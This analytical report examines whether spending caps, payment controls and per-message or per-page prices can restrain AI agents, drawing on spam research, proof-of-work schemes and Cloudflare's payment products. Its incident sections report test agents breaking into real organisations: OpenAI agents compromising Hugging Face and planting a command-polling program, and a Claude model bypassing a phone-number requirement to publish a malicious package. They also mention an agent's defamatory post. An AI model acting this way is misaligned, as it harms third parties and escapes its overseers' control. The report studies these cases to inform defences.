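OpenAI later connected three alerts from its systems with the agents' behaviour. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, there was a second alert after the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later. On 19 July, a tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions, which led OpenAI to discover the intrusion.

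None of the three alerts was about spending. OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked at spending data, so such data could have played an unreported part. METR does not mention spending data either, but this is even weaker evidence that none was used, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the company's own investigation. OpenAI had warnings well before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

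Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model that sorts the company's security alerts had connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face about tokens it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those tokens after the attack.

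OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes each case.

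In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of company data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The remaining run shows that a limit on money can block one route to an attack without preventing the attack. Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the address. It found no free phone number, and its several attempts to get money for one all failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it, opened the PyPI account and published the package.

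The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used passwords it collected there to get further into the company's systems. The agent did all this under what was effectively a purchase cap of zero.

| Case | Purchases | Who supplied the computing | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | None reported | OpenAI, a Modal customer, Hugging Face | Security monitoring at both companies |
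| Company with a matching name (Opus 4.7) | None reported | Anthropic's test setup | Anthropic's review of past runs |
| Malicious package (Mythos 5) | None; failed to get money for a phone number | Anthropic's test setup, then the machines that ran the package | Anthropic's review; PyPI had already removed the package automatically |
| Scan of 9,000 targets (internal model) | None reported | Anthropic's test setup | Anthropic's review of past runs |

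Anthropic began its review on 23 July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic gives no computing costs and does not say whether it checked for unusual spending. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so those six would have had to cost many times the average to show up in total spending. A spending alarm on each run might have worked better, but only if the attacks used far more tokens than legitimate attempts.

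In an earlier case, OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the company did not find out until August. Whatever the agents spent, their spending did not lead OpenAI to discover the access at the time.

### What one attempt costs

Published tests give a better idea of when an attack is expensive. In December 2025, researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme and MATS, a research training programme, reported a test in which agents, working only in simulation, searched 2,849 recently published smart contracts for unknown weaknesses. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The search with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

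The agents found two weaknesses, at an average cost of $1,738 each. A thief could have used them to steal $3,694. That is only about $1.06 of harm per dollar spent, close to the figure for an unwanted purchase. A $20 budget would have paid for checking 16 contracts, with roughly a 1% chance of finding one of the two weaknesses.

However, costs were falling quickly. In the same study, the number of tokens that Claude models needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations, so the same budget bought more than three times as many attacks. The value of a weakness also varies widely, and a single valuable contract would have changed the ratio greatly.

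Work on larger programs costs more. In a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ended in August 2025, automated systems looked for weaknesses in widely used open-source software and repaired them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That figure covers defensive work, including the repairs, so it is only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay.

Exploring a whole network can take many hours. In a December 2025 study, Stanford researchers and their colleagues had an agent called ARTEMIS test a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. ARTEMIS ranked second against ten professional testers. Its cheaper version cost about $18 an hour, so a $20 usage budget would have stopped it after about 66 minutes.

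Agents also attack more effectively with larger token budgets. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute reported tests on simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to take over. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved the models' results by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. A token limit therefore restricts how far an agent gets in this kind of work.

### A long attack and a scan at today's prices

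Suppose an agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 needs 100 million tokens to move through a company's network, 99 million of them input and 1 million output. At list prices, the input costs $198 and the output $10, or $208 in total. If all the input qualified for Anthropic's discount on repeated text, which cuts the price to a tenth, the total would be about $30. A $20 budget would run out after about a tenth of the work without the discount and two-thirds with it.

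Suppose the agent only checks 9,000 addresses, as many targets as Anthropic's research model scanned, for one known weakness. The script costs 2 cents to write, as in the earlier page-fetching example. Running it at one address per second takes two and a half hours and adds 12.5 cents for the machine.

The scan costs about 15 cents, so the long attack costs 200 to 1,400 times as much. A $20 budget would stop the long attack but allow more than 130 such scans.

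To attack the weak systems the scan finds, an agent may need to call its model again for each one, which would use up the budget much faster. But if the same few commands work on every system, the script can run them without the model.

### When the victim gets the bill

A model provider identifies its customers by a key, a long string that works much like a password. Anyone who has the key can send requests, and the provider charges the key's owner. An agent that finds someone else's key in a public file could keep working after its budget runs out. If it spends its own $20 and then $5,000 on the stolen key, its operator's records include only the $20.

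These thefts began before agents could carry them out alone. In May 2024, Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, which it estimated could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

The victim's own spending limit may be the first safeguard triggered. If a thief spends $46,000 a day and the provider counts each charge immediately, an alarm set at $200 a day would go off in just over six minutes. But billing data often arrives later. AWS updates the figures behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, and with three updates a day, a thief could spend about $15,000 in the eight hours between them.

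Unlike an alarm, a hard limit stops the thief without the owner having to act. But it also cuts off the owner, because the provider can't tell the owner's requests from the thief's. A company that runs its customer service on the same key would lose that service until someone replaced the key. A thief with dozens of keys could spend a little on each without setting off any alarm.

Stolen access can also do great damage without adding to the victim's bill. The Hugging Face tokens were valuable because they let the agents read and change things. Copying a private dataset may cost its owner nothing extra, so even a well-chosen spending alarm would not detect it.

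On 19 July, agents that had gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud account set up load balancers, which distribute incoming internet traffic among servers. Cloud companies normally charge for these, so the agents probably added to OpenAI's bill. The charge would have been tiny compared with the cost of OpenAI's research, and unusual account requests revealed the agents before any charge did.

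### Which attacks a usage budget restrains

A usage budget restrains an attack that requires the agent to keep reading and thinking, such as searching for an unknown weakness or exploring an unfamiliar network. The budget works best if it covers the whole group of agents, so that one can't continue where another ran out. It must also be lower than the cost of the attack, which is hard to arrange when the agent's legitimate job is just as long. For example, a budget that covers several days of legitimate network testing would not stop the agent from spending those days attacking the wrong network.

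A spending cap has much less effect once someone has found a weakness. In the smart contract test, finding one cost $1,738, but using it again on a similar contract might have cost a few cents. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, another repeated the attack and posted instructions, and within hours hundreds of agents had joined in without having to pay to find the weakness again.

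Code that keeps running by itself uses almost none of an agent's budget. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a small program that checked for new commands every five seconds. The checks ran on Hugging Face's computers and didn't need a model. An agent still had to write the commands, so running out of budget would have ended the agent's part in the attack but left the program in place.

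Code that copies itself doesn't need new commands either. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. If an agent released something similar, its operator would pay only for writing the first copy, because the rest would run on the victims' computers. A worm that consulted a language model at every step would be easier to stop, since the provider could block its API key, unless it carried stolen keys or ran a freely available model on the machines it infected.

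Even in a long attack, a budget works only if the agent's operator wants the agent to stop. A criminal who expects to steal $100,000 has good reason to raise a $20 budget to $208. A budget is more useful against behaviour like that in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, where nobody had asked for an attack on a real company and the agents could not raise their own budgets.

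## Did payment controls stop email spammers, and would they stop agents?

A criminal can raise his own agent's budget, but he still has to collect the money he expects to make. Commercial email spam is the best evidence that collecting it can be a weak point. Sending spam cost almost nothing, so a spending limit would hardly have hindered spammers. But they were selling things and needed a way to take customers' payments.

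### What 350 million emails earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam leads to a sale. They worked from inside Storm, a large botnet whose operators sent orders to infected computers through relays. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in spam that Storm would have sent anyway. The new links led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website that the researchers controlled. It returned an error at checkout, so they counted attempted purchases and took no money.

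Over 26 days, Storm assigned 347,590,389 pharmacy emails through these relays. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails assigned. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million.

Kanich and colleagues estimate that about half of this revenue would have gone to the business behind the pharmacy, leaving the spammer less than $4 per million emails. Botnet operators charged outside customers a little under $80 per million, about 20 times as much. The campaign could therefore make a profit only if the sender avoided that price, and the researchers suspect that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. If the whole botnet had sent this spam all year, sales might have reached $3.5 million.

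The researchers warn against applying their rate to other spam, and 28 orders is a small sample. Still, at Storm's rate, the earlier $20 mailing of 200,000 emails would bring in $1.57 of sales, though mail from a reputable service would probably reach more inboxes.

### Most of the trade used three banks

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the spam business from the email to the delivered product. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months and visited the sites. The sites selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software belonged to 45 sales programmes. A programme typically supplied the online shop, the payment system and the goods, and paid spammers 30% to 50% of each sale.

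The researchers tried to buy from these sites 120 times with prepaid Visa cards, and 76 payments were authorised. The card issuer's records showed that only 13 acquiring banks (the banks that collect card payments for sellers) handled them. Three of these banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. That figure assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, which was true in the test purchases with two exceptions.

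Spammers could replace almost everything else quickly. A domain name cost less than a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. To get a new account for card payments, a seller had to satisfy a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor, which took days or weeks. Few banks would knowingly accept this business. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

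Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. An investigator could identify a seller's new bank by making one purchase, much faster than the seller could open another account.

### What happened when card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa classed online medicine sales as high-risk, required banks that took on new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital, and raised its fines. Brand owners had also agreed on a complaints procedure with the card networks. Under this procedure, a brand owner buys a counterfeit from a site, the card network traces the acquiring bank, and the bank must deal with the seller or risk a fine.

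In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked 40 programmes over two years by placing 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded. Whenever a programme stopped using a payment account, they recorded which bank handled its next sale, if there was one.

| Goods sold | Brand owner complained? | Accounts no longer in use | Next sale at same bank | Next sale at another bank | No further sale |
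|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | No | 141 | 49 | 66 | 26 (18%) |
| Medicines | Yes | 32 | 3 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Software | No | 44 | 18 | 18 | 8 (18%) |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 2 | 8 | 6 (38%) |

Few programmes stayed with the same bank after a complaint. The complaints hit software sellers hardest because one large software company pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened. In late November 2011, a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. At least two software programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products, though a member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all of them had closed.

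Medicine sellers mostly moved to another bank, but this could still be expensive. Payment providers commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

Some sellers disguised their medicine sales as other goods, such as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 almost 90% of medicine sales carried the correct category code, but in the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a wrong one. Other sellers demanded photo ID from new customers to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

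There is good evidence that payment controls nearly wiped out credit card sales of pirated software and made selling medicines harder. But McCoy and colleagues measured accounts and sales, so their results don't show how much less spam people received, if any. They may also have counted some wary sellers as closed, because several programmes had learned to refuse test purchases.

### Controls on income and controls on cost

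These measures worked on what spammers earned, whereas a spending cap works on what they pay. Suppose someone sends *n* messages, each costing *c* and earning *s* on average after commissions. If running the operation costs a further *F*, then

profit = *n*(*s* − *c*) − *F*.

A control on cost raises *c*. For example, Google (2015) says it made its accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market, where bulk abusers buy them. A control on income lowers *s*. If a seller can't collect any payments, *s* is zero, and sending is unprofitable even when every message is free. A spending cap changes neither *c* nor *s* and only limits total spending, *n* × *c*.

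At the rate Kanich and colleagues measured, Storm's pharmacy spam would have earned its owners about $1.75 million a year. They guess that running it cost roughly as much as employing two or three good programmers. If an ID check had cut completed orders to 10% of their usual number, as that one spammer claimed, the owners' income would have dropped to $175,000, which might not have covered that cost. Postage of about $3.50 per million emails would have reduced profit by the same amount, if anyone had been able to collect it.

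Everyone else could have gained much more than the spammers lost, since Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs others about 100 times the revenue it brings in.

### Finding fraud where the money leaves

Two employees of the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company Grab generalise this pattern in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026). They argue that organised fraudsters can't simultaneously operate on a large scale, keep their costs low and spread the proceeds among many recipients. A script can open more and more fake accounts at a falling cost per account, but every bank card or merchant account that receives money needs its own identity check. Fraudsters who want scale at low cost therefore have to reuse a small number of recipients.

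In one fraud at Grab, thousands of fake accounts used promotional codes to book free or nearly free trips with complicit drivers, who collected the money. A spending cap on each passenger account would have caught almost nothing. Using the codes was weak evidence of fraud, because only about 16% of the people who used them on one sampled day were confirmed fraudsters.

He and Loh looked for drivers with an unusually high share of such trips, giving less weight to high shares based on only a few trips. If 20% of all trips use a code, a driver's only two passengers may both have used one by chance, but 950 out of 1,000 is almost certainly not a coincidence. At a strict threshold, the method picked out 59 drivers on the sampled day. These drivers were linked to 3,196 suspicious passenger accounts, of which 2,994 (94%) were confirmed as fraudulent. Those 2,994 made up about 90% of all known fraudulent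 accounts.

The evidence covers only two frauds on Grab's platform. Grab had paused some promotions before it began using the method, so the later fall in fraud doesn't show how much the method prevented. He and Loh acknowledge that the method is weak against infrequent fraud by scattered individuals.

### Getting paid without a bank

He and Loh expect their rule to weaken where criminals can exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money without strict checks. Cryptocurrency did little to help spammers in 2012. McCoy and colleagues report that some software sellers tried Bitcoin after they lost the ability to take card payments, apparently without success. Shoppers who found Bitcoin inconvenient could buy elsewhere.

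A victim of extortion can't choose whom to pay. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast, paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, to criminals who had attacked its computer systems. The payment didn't go through an acquiring bank, which could have refused it. The US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin the following month, so authorities can sometimes seize ransom payments, but only after the victim has paid.

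Some abuse doesn't need a paying customer or victim. The group that opened more than 130,000 free accounts mined cryptocurrency directly, so card networks had no sale to block, although an exchange that checks identities could still refuse to convert the coins.

### Agents that people run for profit

Controls on income should also work against people who use agents to sell things to the public, though this is an inference from human spammers. An agent can write the advertisements, build the shop and answer customers, but its operator still needs an account that can receive card payments. The acquiring bank can close that account whether a person or an agent wrote the emails.

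Personal messages would make such an operator more vulnerable to a loss of income. At half a cent each, messages from Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $5,000 per million. If the operator's share of each sale is $49, as in the Storm campaign, one message in about 9,800 must lead to a sale to cover the model's fee. The Storm campaign made one sale per 12.4 million messages. Well-written personal messages might reach the required rate, but if the operator then lost half of its payments, it would need one sale per 4,900 messages.

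Agents could also weaken these controls. He and Loh's rule depends on identity checks that don't become easier to pass with repetition. If agents learned to pass them with forged documents, or to recruit people willing to lend their bank accounts, sellers could open new accounts faster than investigators found the old ones. Investigators could respond by using agents to make test purchases.

### Agents with no income to cut off

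An agent stuck in a loop usually earns nothing from it. In the formula, *s* is already zero, so a control on income has nothing to reduce. When automatic responders answer each other thousands of times, no customer pays for any of the messages.

When an agent does harm because its goal was badly specified, blocking payments to its operator does not remove the reason for the harm either. The AI Village agent thanked Rob Pike as an act of kindness and had nothing to sell. MJ Rathbun's attack damaged Scott Shambaugh's reputation without earning money from its readers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a test.

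Some human attackers don't want money either. Lecture notes from a computer security course at MIT (2014) set aside political attacks for this reason. Deterring these attackers would probably require punishing them afterward, but it is often hard to prove who was responsible.

Other operators have an income, but it doesn't come from the harmful activity. A company might sell good software and run a sales agent that emails far too many people. Closing its payment account would stop its honest sales too. The threat of closure might persuade the company to supervise its agent, but the card networks designed their complaints procedure for counterfeits, and a bank has little reason to drop a profitable customer over annoying emails.

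Even when people are paid for an activity, ending the payments may not reduce it. Curl, for example, received more vulnerability reports after it stopped paying for them. Many people were willing to send reports without pay because AI did much of the work.

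## Can free actions be given a price?

Charging for every email or page request would raise an agent's costs, even if it has no income, and a spending cap would then count actions it now misses. Researchers have proposed such charges for email since 1992, and companies have begun to charge for web pages. The schemes differ in who pays whom, and some produce no bill that a cap could count.

### Computing time as postage

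Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992) proposed making a sender's computer solve a problem that is "moderately hard, but not intractable", such as extracting a square root modulo a prime number. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor later described a rule, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, that a stranger's email reaches your inbox only with proof that the sender's computer worked for perhaps 10 seconds on that message to you. Such a computation is called proof of work.

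The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), describe how it works.

1. The sender's computer puts together a string from the recipient's address, the time and a number it can vary.
2. It computes the string's hash, the kind of short fingerprint that payment mandates also use. Changing the number gives an unpredictable new hash, so the computer can only proceed by trial and error.
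3. It keeps changing the number until the hash begins with the required number of zeros.
4. The recipient's computer computes the hash once to check the zeros. It also checks that the address is right, the time is recent and nobody has used this solution before.

Because the string contains the address, a sender can't use one solution for a million people.

The sender uses electricity and machine time to solve the puzzle before sending, and the recipient is not paid. There is no charge for a purchase cap to count. A usage budget counts the work only if it includes computing time, and then the charge is tiny. At the earlier price of 5 cents an hour for a machine, a 10-second puzzle costs about 0.014 cents, so $20 covers 144,000 emails. A puzzle that cost 2 cents would take 24 minutes to solve.

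### The newsletter problem

Charging 2 cents in real money per message would limit an agent with a $20 budget to 1,000 messages. It would also cost a weekly newsletter with 100,000 subscribers $2,000 an issue, or $104,000 a year.

A lower charge doesn't solve this. If the charge is *p* dollars per message, the agent can send 20/*p* messages and the newsletter pays 100,000*p* dollars, so halving the newsletter's bill doubles the number of messages the agent can send.

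| Charge per message | Agent's messages for $20 | Newsletter's cost per issue | Harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second puzzle (0.014 cents) | 144,000 | $14 | 600 |
| 43-second puzzle (0.06 cents) | 33,000 | $60 | 139 |
| 346-second puzzle (0.48 cents) | 4,200 | $480 | 17 |
| 2 cents | 1,000 | $2,000 | 4.2 |
| 8.3 cents | 240 | $8,300 | 1 |

The last column again values ten seconds of a recipient's time at 8.3 cents, and the table leaves out the cost of writing and sending the messages. An 8.3-cent charge makes the sender pay for exactly the time an unwanted email wastes. But the newsletter's subscribers asked for it, so its charge should be zero, and a flat charge would be the same for both.

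In slides from July 2004, Laurie and Clayton estimated that a one-cent charge on each email would cost $91 billion a year in total, which matches their count of 25 billion legitimate emails a day.

### Could a puzzle stop spam without stopping honest senders?

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that the world's 260 million internet-connected computers each sent about 100 legitimate emails a day. About 40% of legitimate email came from mailing lists, and they excused the lists from solving a puzzle for every subscriber. That left an average of 60 emails per computer per day that would need a puzzle.

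The first estimate assumes that spammers buy their own computers. A machine, its electricity and its connection cost about $1 a day, and the spammer wants another $1 a day per machine as income. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email. If that price returned, a machine would cover the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day. To limit it to 2,000, the puzzle required for each email must take 43 seconds to solve.

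This limit would be 33 times what an average honest sender sends. However, spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had. Even on puzzles designed to narrow the difference in speed, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest, which cut the margin from 33 times to about 8 times.

They then supposed that spammers use a million hijacked computers and pay for none of them. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean allowing 250 million spam emails a day, or 250 per hijacked computer. To enforce that limit, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The limit would be only about four times the number of emails an average honest sender sends in a day.

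Many honest people send far more email than average. In one weekday's records from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average and 0.62% more than eight times. An hourly limit would affect more of them, because people send email in bursts, while a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night. Spread over a day, 250 emails is about 11 an hour, and Laurie and Clayton found that a limit of 11 an hour would inconvenience 13% of legitimate users.

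The calculation used real records of honest senders, but the million hijacked machines and the return of the 0.1-cent price were guesses, with reasons given for both. Back objected that it ignored schemes that charge only for a first contact. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that the aim was to test proof of work by itself, and that the alternatives might change the result but would add many complications. Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to an article on the internet policy site CircleID.

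A runaway agent is easier to limit than a spammer because it probably has no hijacked machines. If it ran on one computer, a puzzle that took 43 seconds per email would delay it enough to hold it to 2,000 emails a day, whatever its budget. If it could rent 50 machines, it could send 100,000 emails in a day for about $60. The puzzle would hardly have slowed the AI Village agents, which attempted about 300 emails in two weeks.

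### A deposit that the recipient may keep

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond", a charge that depends on what the recipient thinks of the message.

1. The recipient announces a price for messages from strangers, say 10 cents.
2. A stranger deposits at least that much with the message. The mail system destroys any first message that arrives without a deposit.
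3. The recipient reads the message, then keeps the deposit or returns it.
4. Once the recipient accepts a sender, later messages need no deposit.

The sender pays only if the recipient decides to keep the deposit. Sending a newsletter to people who have already accepted it costs nothing. For messages to strangers, the average cost is the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. With a 10-cent deposit, if recipients keep nine deposits in ten from a pushy sales agent, each message costs 9 cents on average and $20 lasts for about 220 messages. If they keep only one in ten from an agent with useful questions, $20 lasts for 2,000.

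The cap must count a deposit when the agent pays it, not when the agent loses it. Suppose recipients take a day to decide whether to return a deposit. If the cap counted only lost deposits, an agent could send 5,000 messages, with $500 at stake, before any of that money counted toward the cap. Counting each deposit immediately and adding it back when it is returned would limit the agent to 200 undecided messages at a time. Useful agents would also sometimes have to wait for replies before sending more.

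With some combinations of costs and benefits, deposits in Loder and colleagues' model do better than even a perfect spam filter, because a sender can in effect pay someone to read a message that the filter would have blocked. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that greedy recipients may set the price too high. They also describe a 2003 experiment by Kraut and colleagues in which people who had to pay for email sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully, but recipients did not take postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

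*Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, raises several practical objections. Fraudsters could lure people into writing to them and keep the deposits. Someone would have to settle an enormous number of tiny payments. A deposit of $2, trivial to an American, would be a large part of a week's spare money for someone at an internet café in Ghana. That person might also have no bank account to pay it from.

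Payments have since become cheaper. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper say in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026) that payments in stablecoins (digital tokens that track an ordinary currency) can settle in under a second for a fraction of a cent, though their employer, Cloudflare, is building a business on such payments. The fraud objection is stronger for agents than it was for people. A sales agent that answers every enquiry could lose its whole budget to a few hundred fake customers who each keep 10 cents.

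Curl's lead developer rejected a fee for vulnerability reports, but a refundable deposit might suit the project better. Suppose curl required $5 per report and returned it for every report made in good faith. An agent with $20 could have four reports under review at a time, compared with the 667 it could otherwise submit. A lost deposit would pay for ten minutes of a maintainer's time at $30 an hour. The deposit would still exclude some volunteers, and anyone who sent a flood of accurate but trivial reports would get every deposit back.

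### A puzzle at the door of a website

Anubis applies the idea behind Hashcash to web pages. Site owners install it in front of their servers to deter AI scrapers. Ormandy explains in *Anubis* (2025) that a new visitor's browser receives a string and must find a number that, when added to the end of the string, gives a hash starting with four zeros. The hash is written in base 16, so on average one attempt in 16⁴, or 65,536, succeeds. Once the browser finds such a number, the site issues a token that admits the visitor for seven days.

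As with Hashcash, the visitor spends computing time and the site receives no money. The argument for Anubis is that one person barely notices the puzzle, while the computing time adds up for a scraper.

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, estimated that a week's access to every site using the project would cost "approximately $0". He used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of sites. The small machine that Google offers for free could make about 2.1 million attempts a second, so it would need six minutes to get access to all of them.

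That assumes one token per site. On the forum Hacker News, Symbiote reported that a site had served more than a million requests to over 500,000 addresses, which apparently belonged to hijacked computers. Another commenter pointed out that a scraper working this way would need 500,000 tokens. The Linux kernel's sites also received requests from "millions of ips", according to a thread started by monsieuricon, who was installing Anubis there.

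The reply is right about the number of puzzles, but the conclusion about cost still holds. At Ormandy's speed, 500,000 puzzles take about 4.3 hours, which costs 22 cents at 5 cents an hour. Even a new puzzle for every page would add only about 0.03 seconds to each request, so the script that could fetch 1.44 million pages for $20 would still fetch about 1.4 million. If the hijacked computers solve the puzzles themselves, their owners pay for the computing time.

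Making the puzzle harder burdens people before it deters scrapers. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes that a browser makes about half a million attempts a second, a hundredth as many as a purpose-built program. A puzzle would need 72 seconds of computing on Ormandy's machine to cost a scraper 0.1 cents per page, and a person's browser would take about five minutes to solve it.

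Puzzles already cost people more than they cost scrapers. Zakaria assumes that each puzzle delays a person by a total of two seconds, which is worth 1.7 cents at $30 an hour. The same puzzle costs a scraper about 0.00004 cents, so the person loses nearly 40,000 times as much. These are rough estimates, but even large errors wouldn't close the gap.

Codeberg, which hosts open-source projects, reported in August 2025 that Anubis had blocked most scraping for several months, until many bots could solve its puzzles. The report comes secondhand from Scrappey, which sells scraping tools and so has an interest in the subject. If it is accurate, the computing cost can't explain the result, because that cost was just as low in the months when Anubis worked. Scrapers probably stayed out because nobody had yet written the code to solve the puzzles. Anubis may also help a site count requests, since a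 scraper that reuses its token is easier to recognise.

### Charging money for a page

Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a scheme in which website owners can charge crawlers real money. The owner sets one price per request for the whole site and chooses, for each crawler, whether to charge it, let it in for free or block it.

1. The crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare, sets up a way to pay and has the crawler sign each request, so that nobody else can run up charges in its name.
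2. The crawler asks for a page. Cloudflare answers with code 402, "Payment Required", and the price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price. To save a step, it can instead state the most it will pay in its first request.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site's owner.

A crawler with no payment arrangement gets no page. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, noticed that some bots it had blocked stopped sending requests after it turned the payment scheme on. That would reduce the load even if the scheme earned nothing. But Stack Overflow gives no figures, and some of the bots could have returned under other identities.

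In July 2026, Cloudflare announced a broader version, the Monetization Gateway, which can charge any caller for a page, a dataset or the use of a tool. The caller doesn't need an account. It receives the price, pays in stablecoins and repeats the request with proof of payment, under an open protocol called x402. Later that month, Cloudflare was taking applications from US sellers for a closed test. It also plans to offer wallets for agents. The owner will be able to set an allowance, a list of approved payees and a maximum payment (Papper, *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, 2026).

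With such a wallet, the agent pays for each page it requests, so the spending cap also limits its requests. At 0.1 cents a page, an agent with $20 can request at most 20,000 pages instead of 1.44 million. If the price covers what a request costs the site, the harm falls to about $1 or less for each dollar the agent spends.

The newsletter problem also applies here, because an archive or a university researcher may want a million pages, which would cost $1,000. An owner can let particular crawlers in for free, but only if the owner knows about them. Charging also requires telling software from people. A scraper can avoid the charge by posing as a human reader through someone's home connection, so billing agents that identify themselves gives scrapers a reason to hide.

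Cloudflare is testing payments based on how AI companies use pages, rather than on each request. *Making AI search smarter* (Conroy, 2026) calls crawling "a crude measure of value", since an AI company may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Payment based on use may be fairer to writers, but it would do less to limit runaway agents. An agent that fetched a million pages and used none of them would owe nothing, although the sites would have served every request, so charging per request is better for limiting the load on servers.

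AI companies now pay publishers mostly in other ways. In *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most of them negotiated individually. A fixed fee for unlimited access would give an agent no price per page, so its spending cap would again register nothing.

### Which harms a price could bring under a cap

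A price works best on bulk messages and page requests. Each one does a small and fairly predictable amount of harm, so a charge of a few cents or less can be proportionate. Whoever runs the receiving service can also refuse anyone who doesn't pay. A price would also restrain criminals who ignore caps, provided they had to pay it themselves. At 2 cents each, a million emails would cost $20,000, while the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam brought in $7.86 of sales per million emails.

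The price has to cover every convenient alternative. Loder and colleagues warn that a tax on one kind of internet traffic can push senders to another. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar switch in Anthropic's test. It couldn't pay for a phone number, so it found an email provider that didn't require one. If sending an email cost 2 cents, an agent told to reach as many people as possible might turn to website contact forms or comments on GitHub.

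A price can do very little to prevent a single defamatory post. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own blog, so Scott Shambaugh could not demand a deposit first, as he could have for an email. A 2-cent charge would have raised the estimated cost of a similar attack from 21 to 23 cents. A charge of $1,000 per post might have prevented it, but would also stop almost everyone with an honest complaint from posting.

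A price also does not restrain an agent that uses other people's resources. The agent can solve puzzles on a hijacked computer or pay for pages with a stolen wallet key, and neither expense counts toward its own spending cap. Charging for pages makes the theft of a key worse, because requests that used to be free now take money from the victim.

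## What slows an agent when money does not?

An agent that prices and spending caps don't stop may still be limited by how many accounts it can open, how soon a new account can post, which sites it can reach, or what it may do without asking permission. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who said they were AI agents. One email lists the obstacles that an agent with almost no money met in 20 hours.

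### An agent with $4.75

The sender described itself as a Claude model with a rented server, a wallet containing $4.75 and a separate budget for model use. It had 24 hours to turn the $4.75 into $10. Its rules prohibited using its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity checks, and claiming to be human when someone sincerely asked.

It reported four main obstacles.

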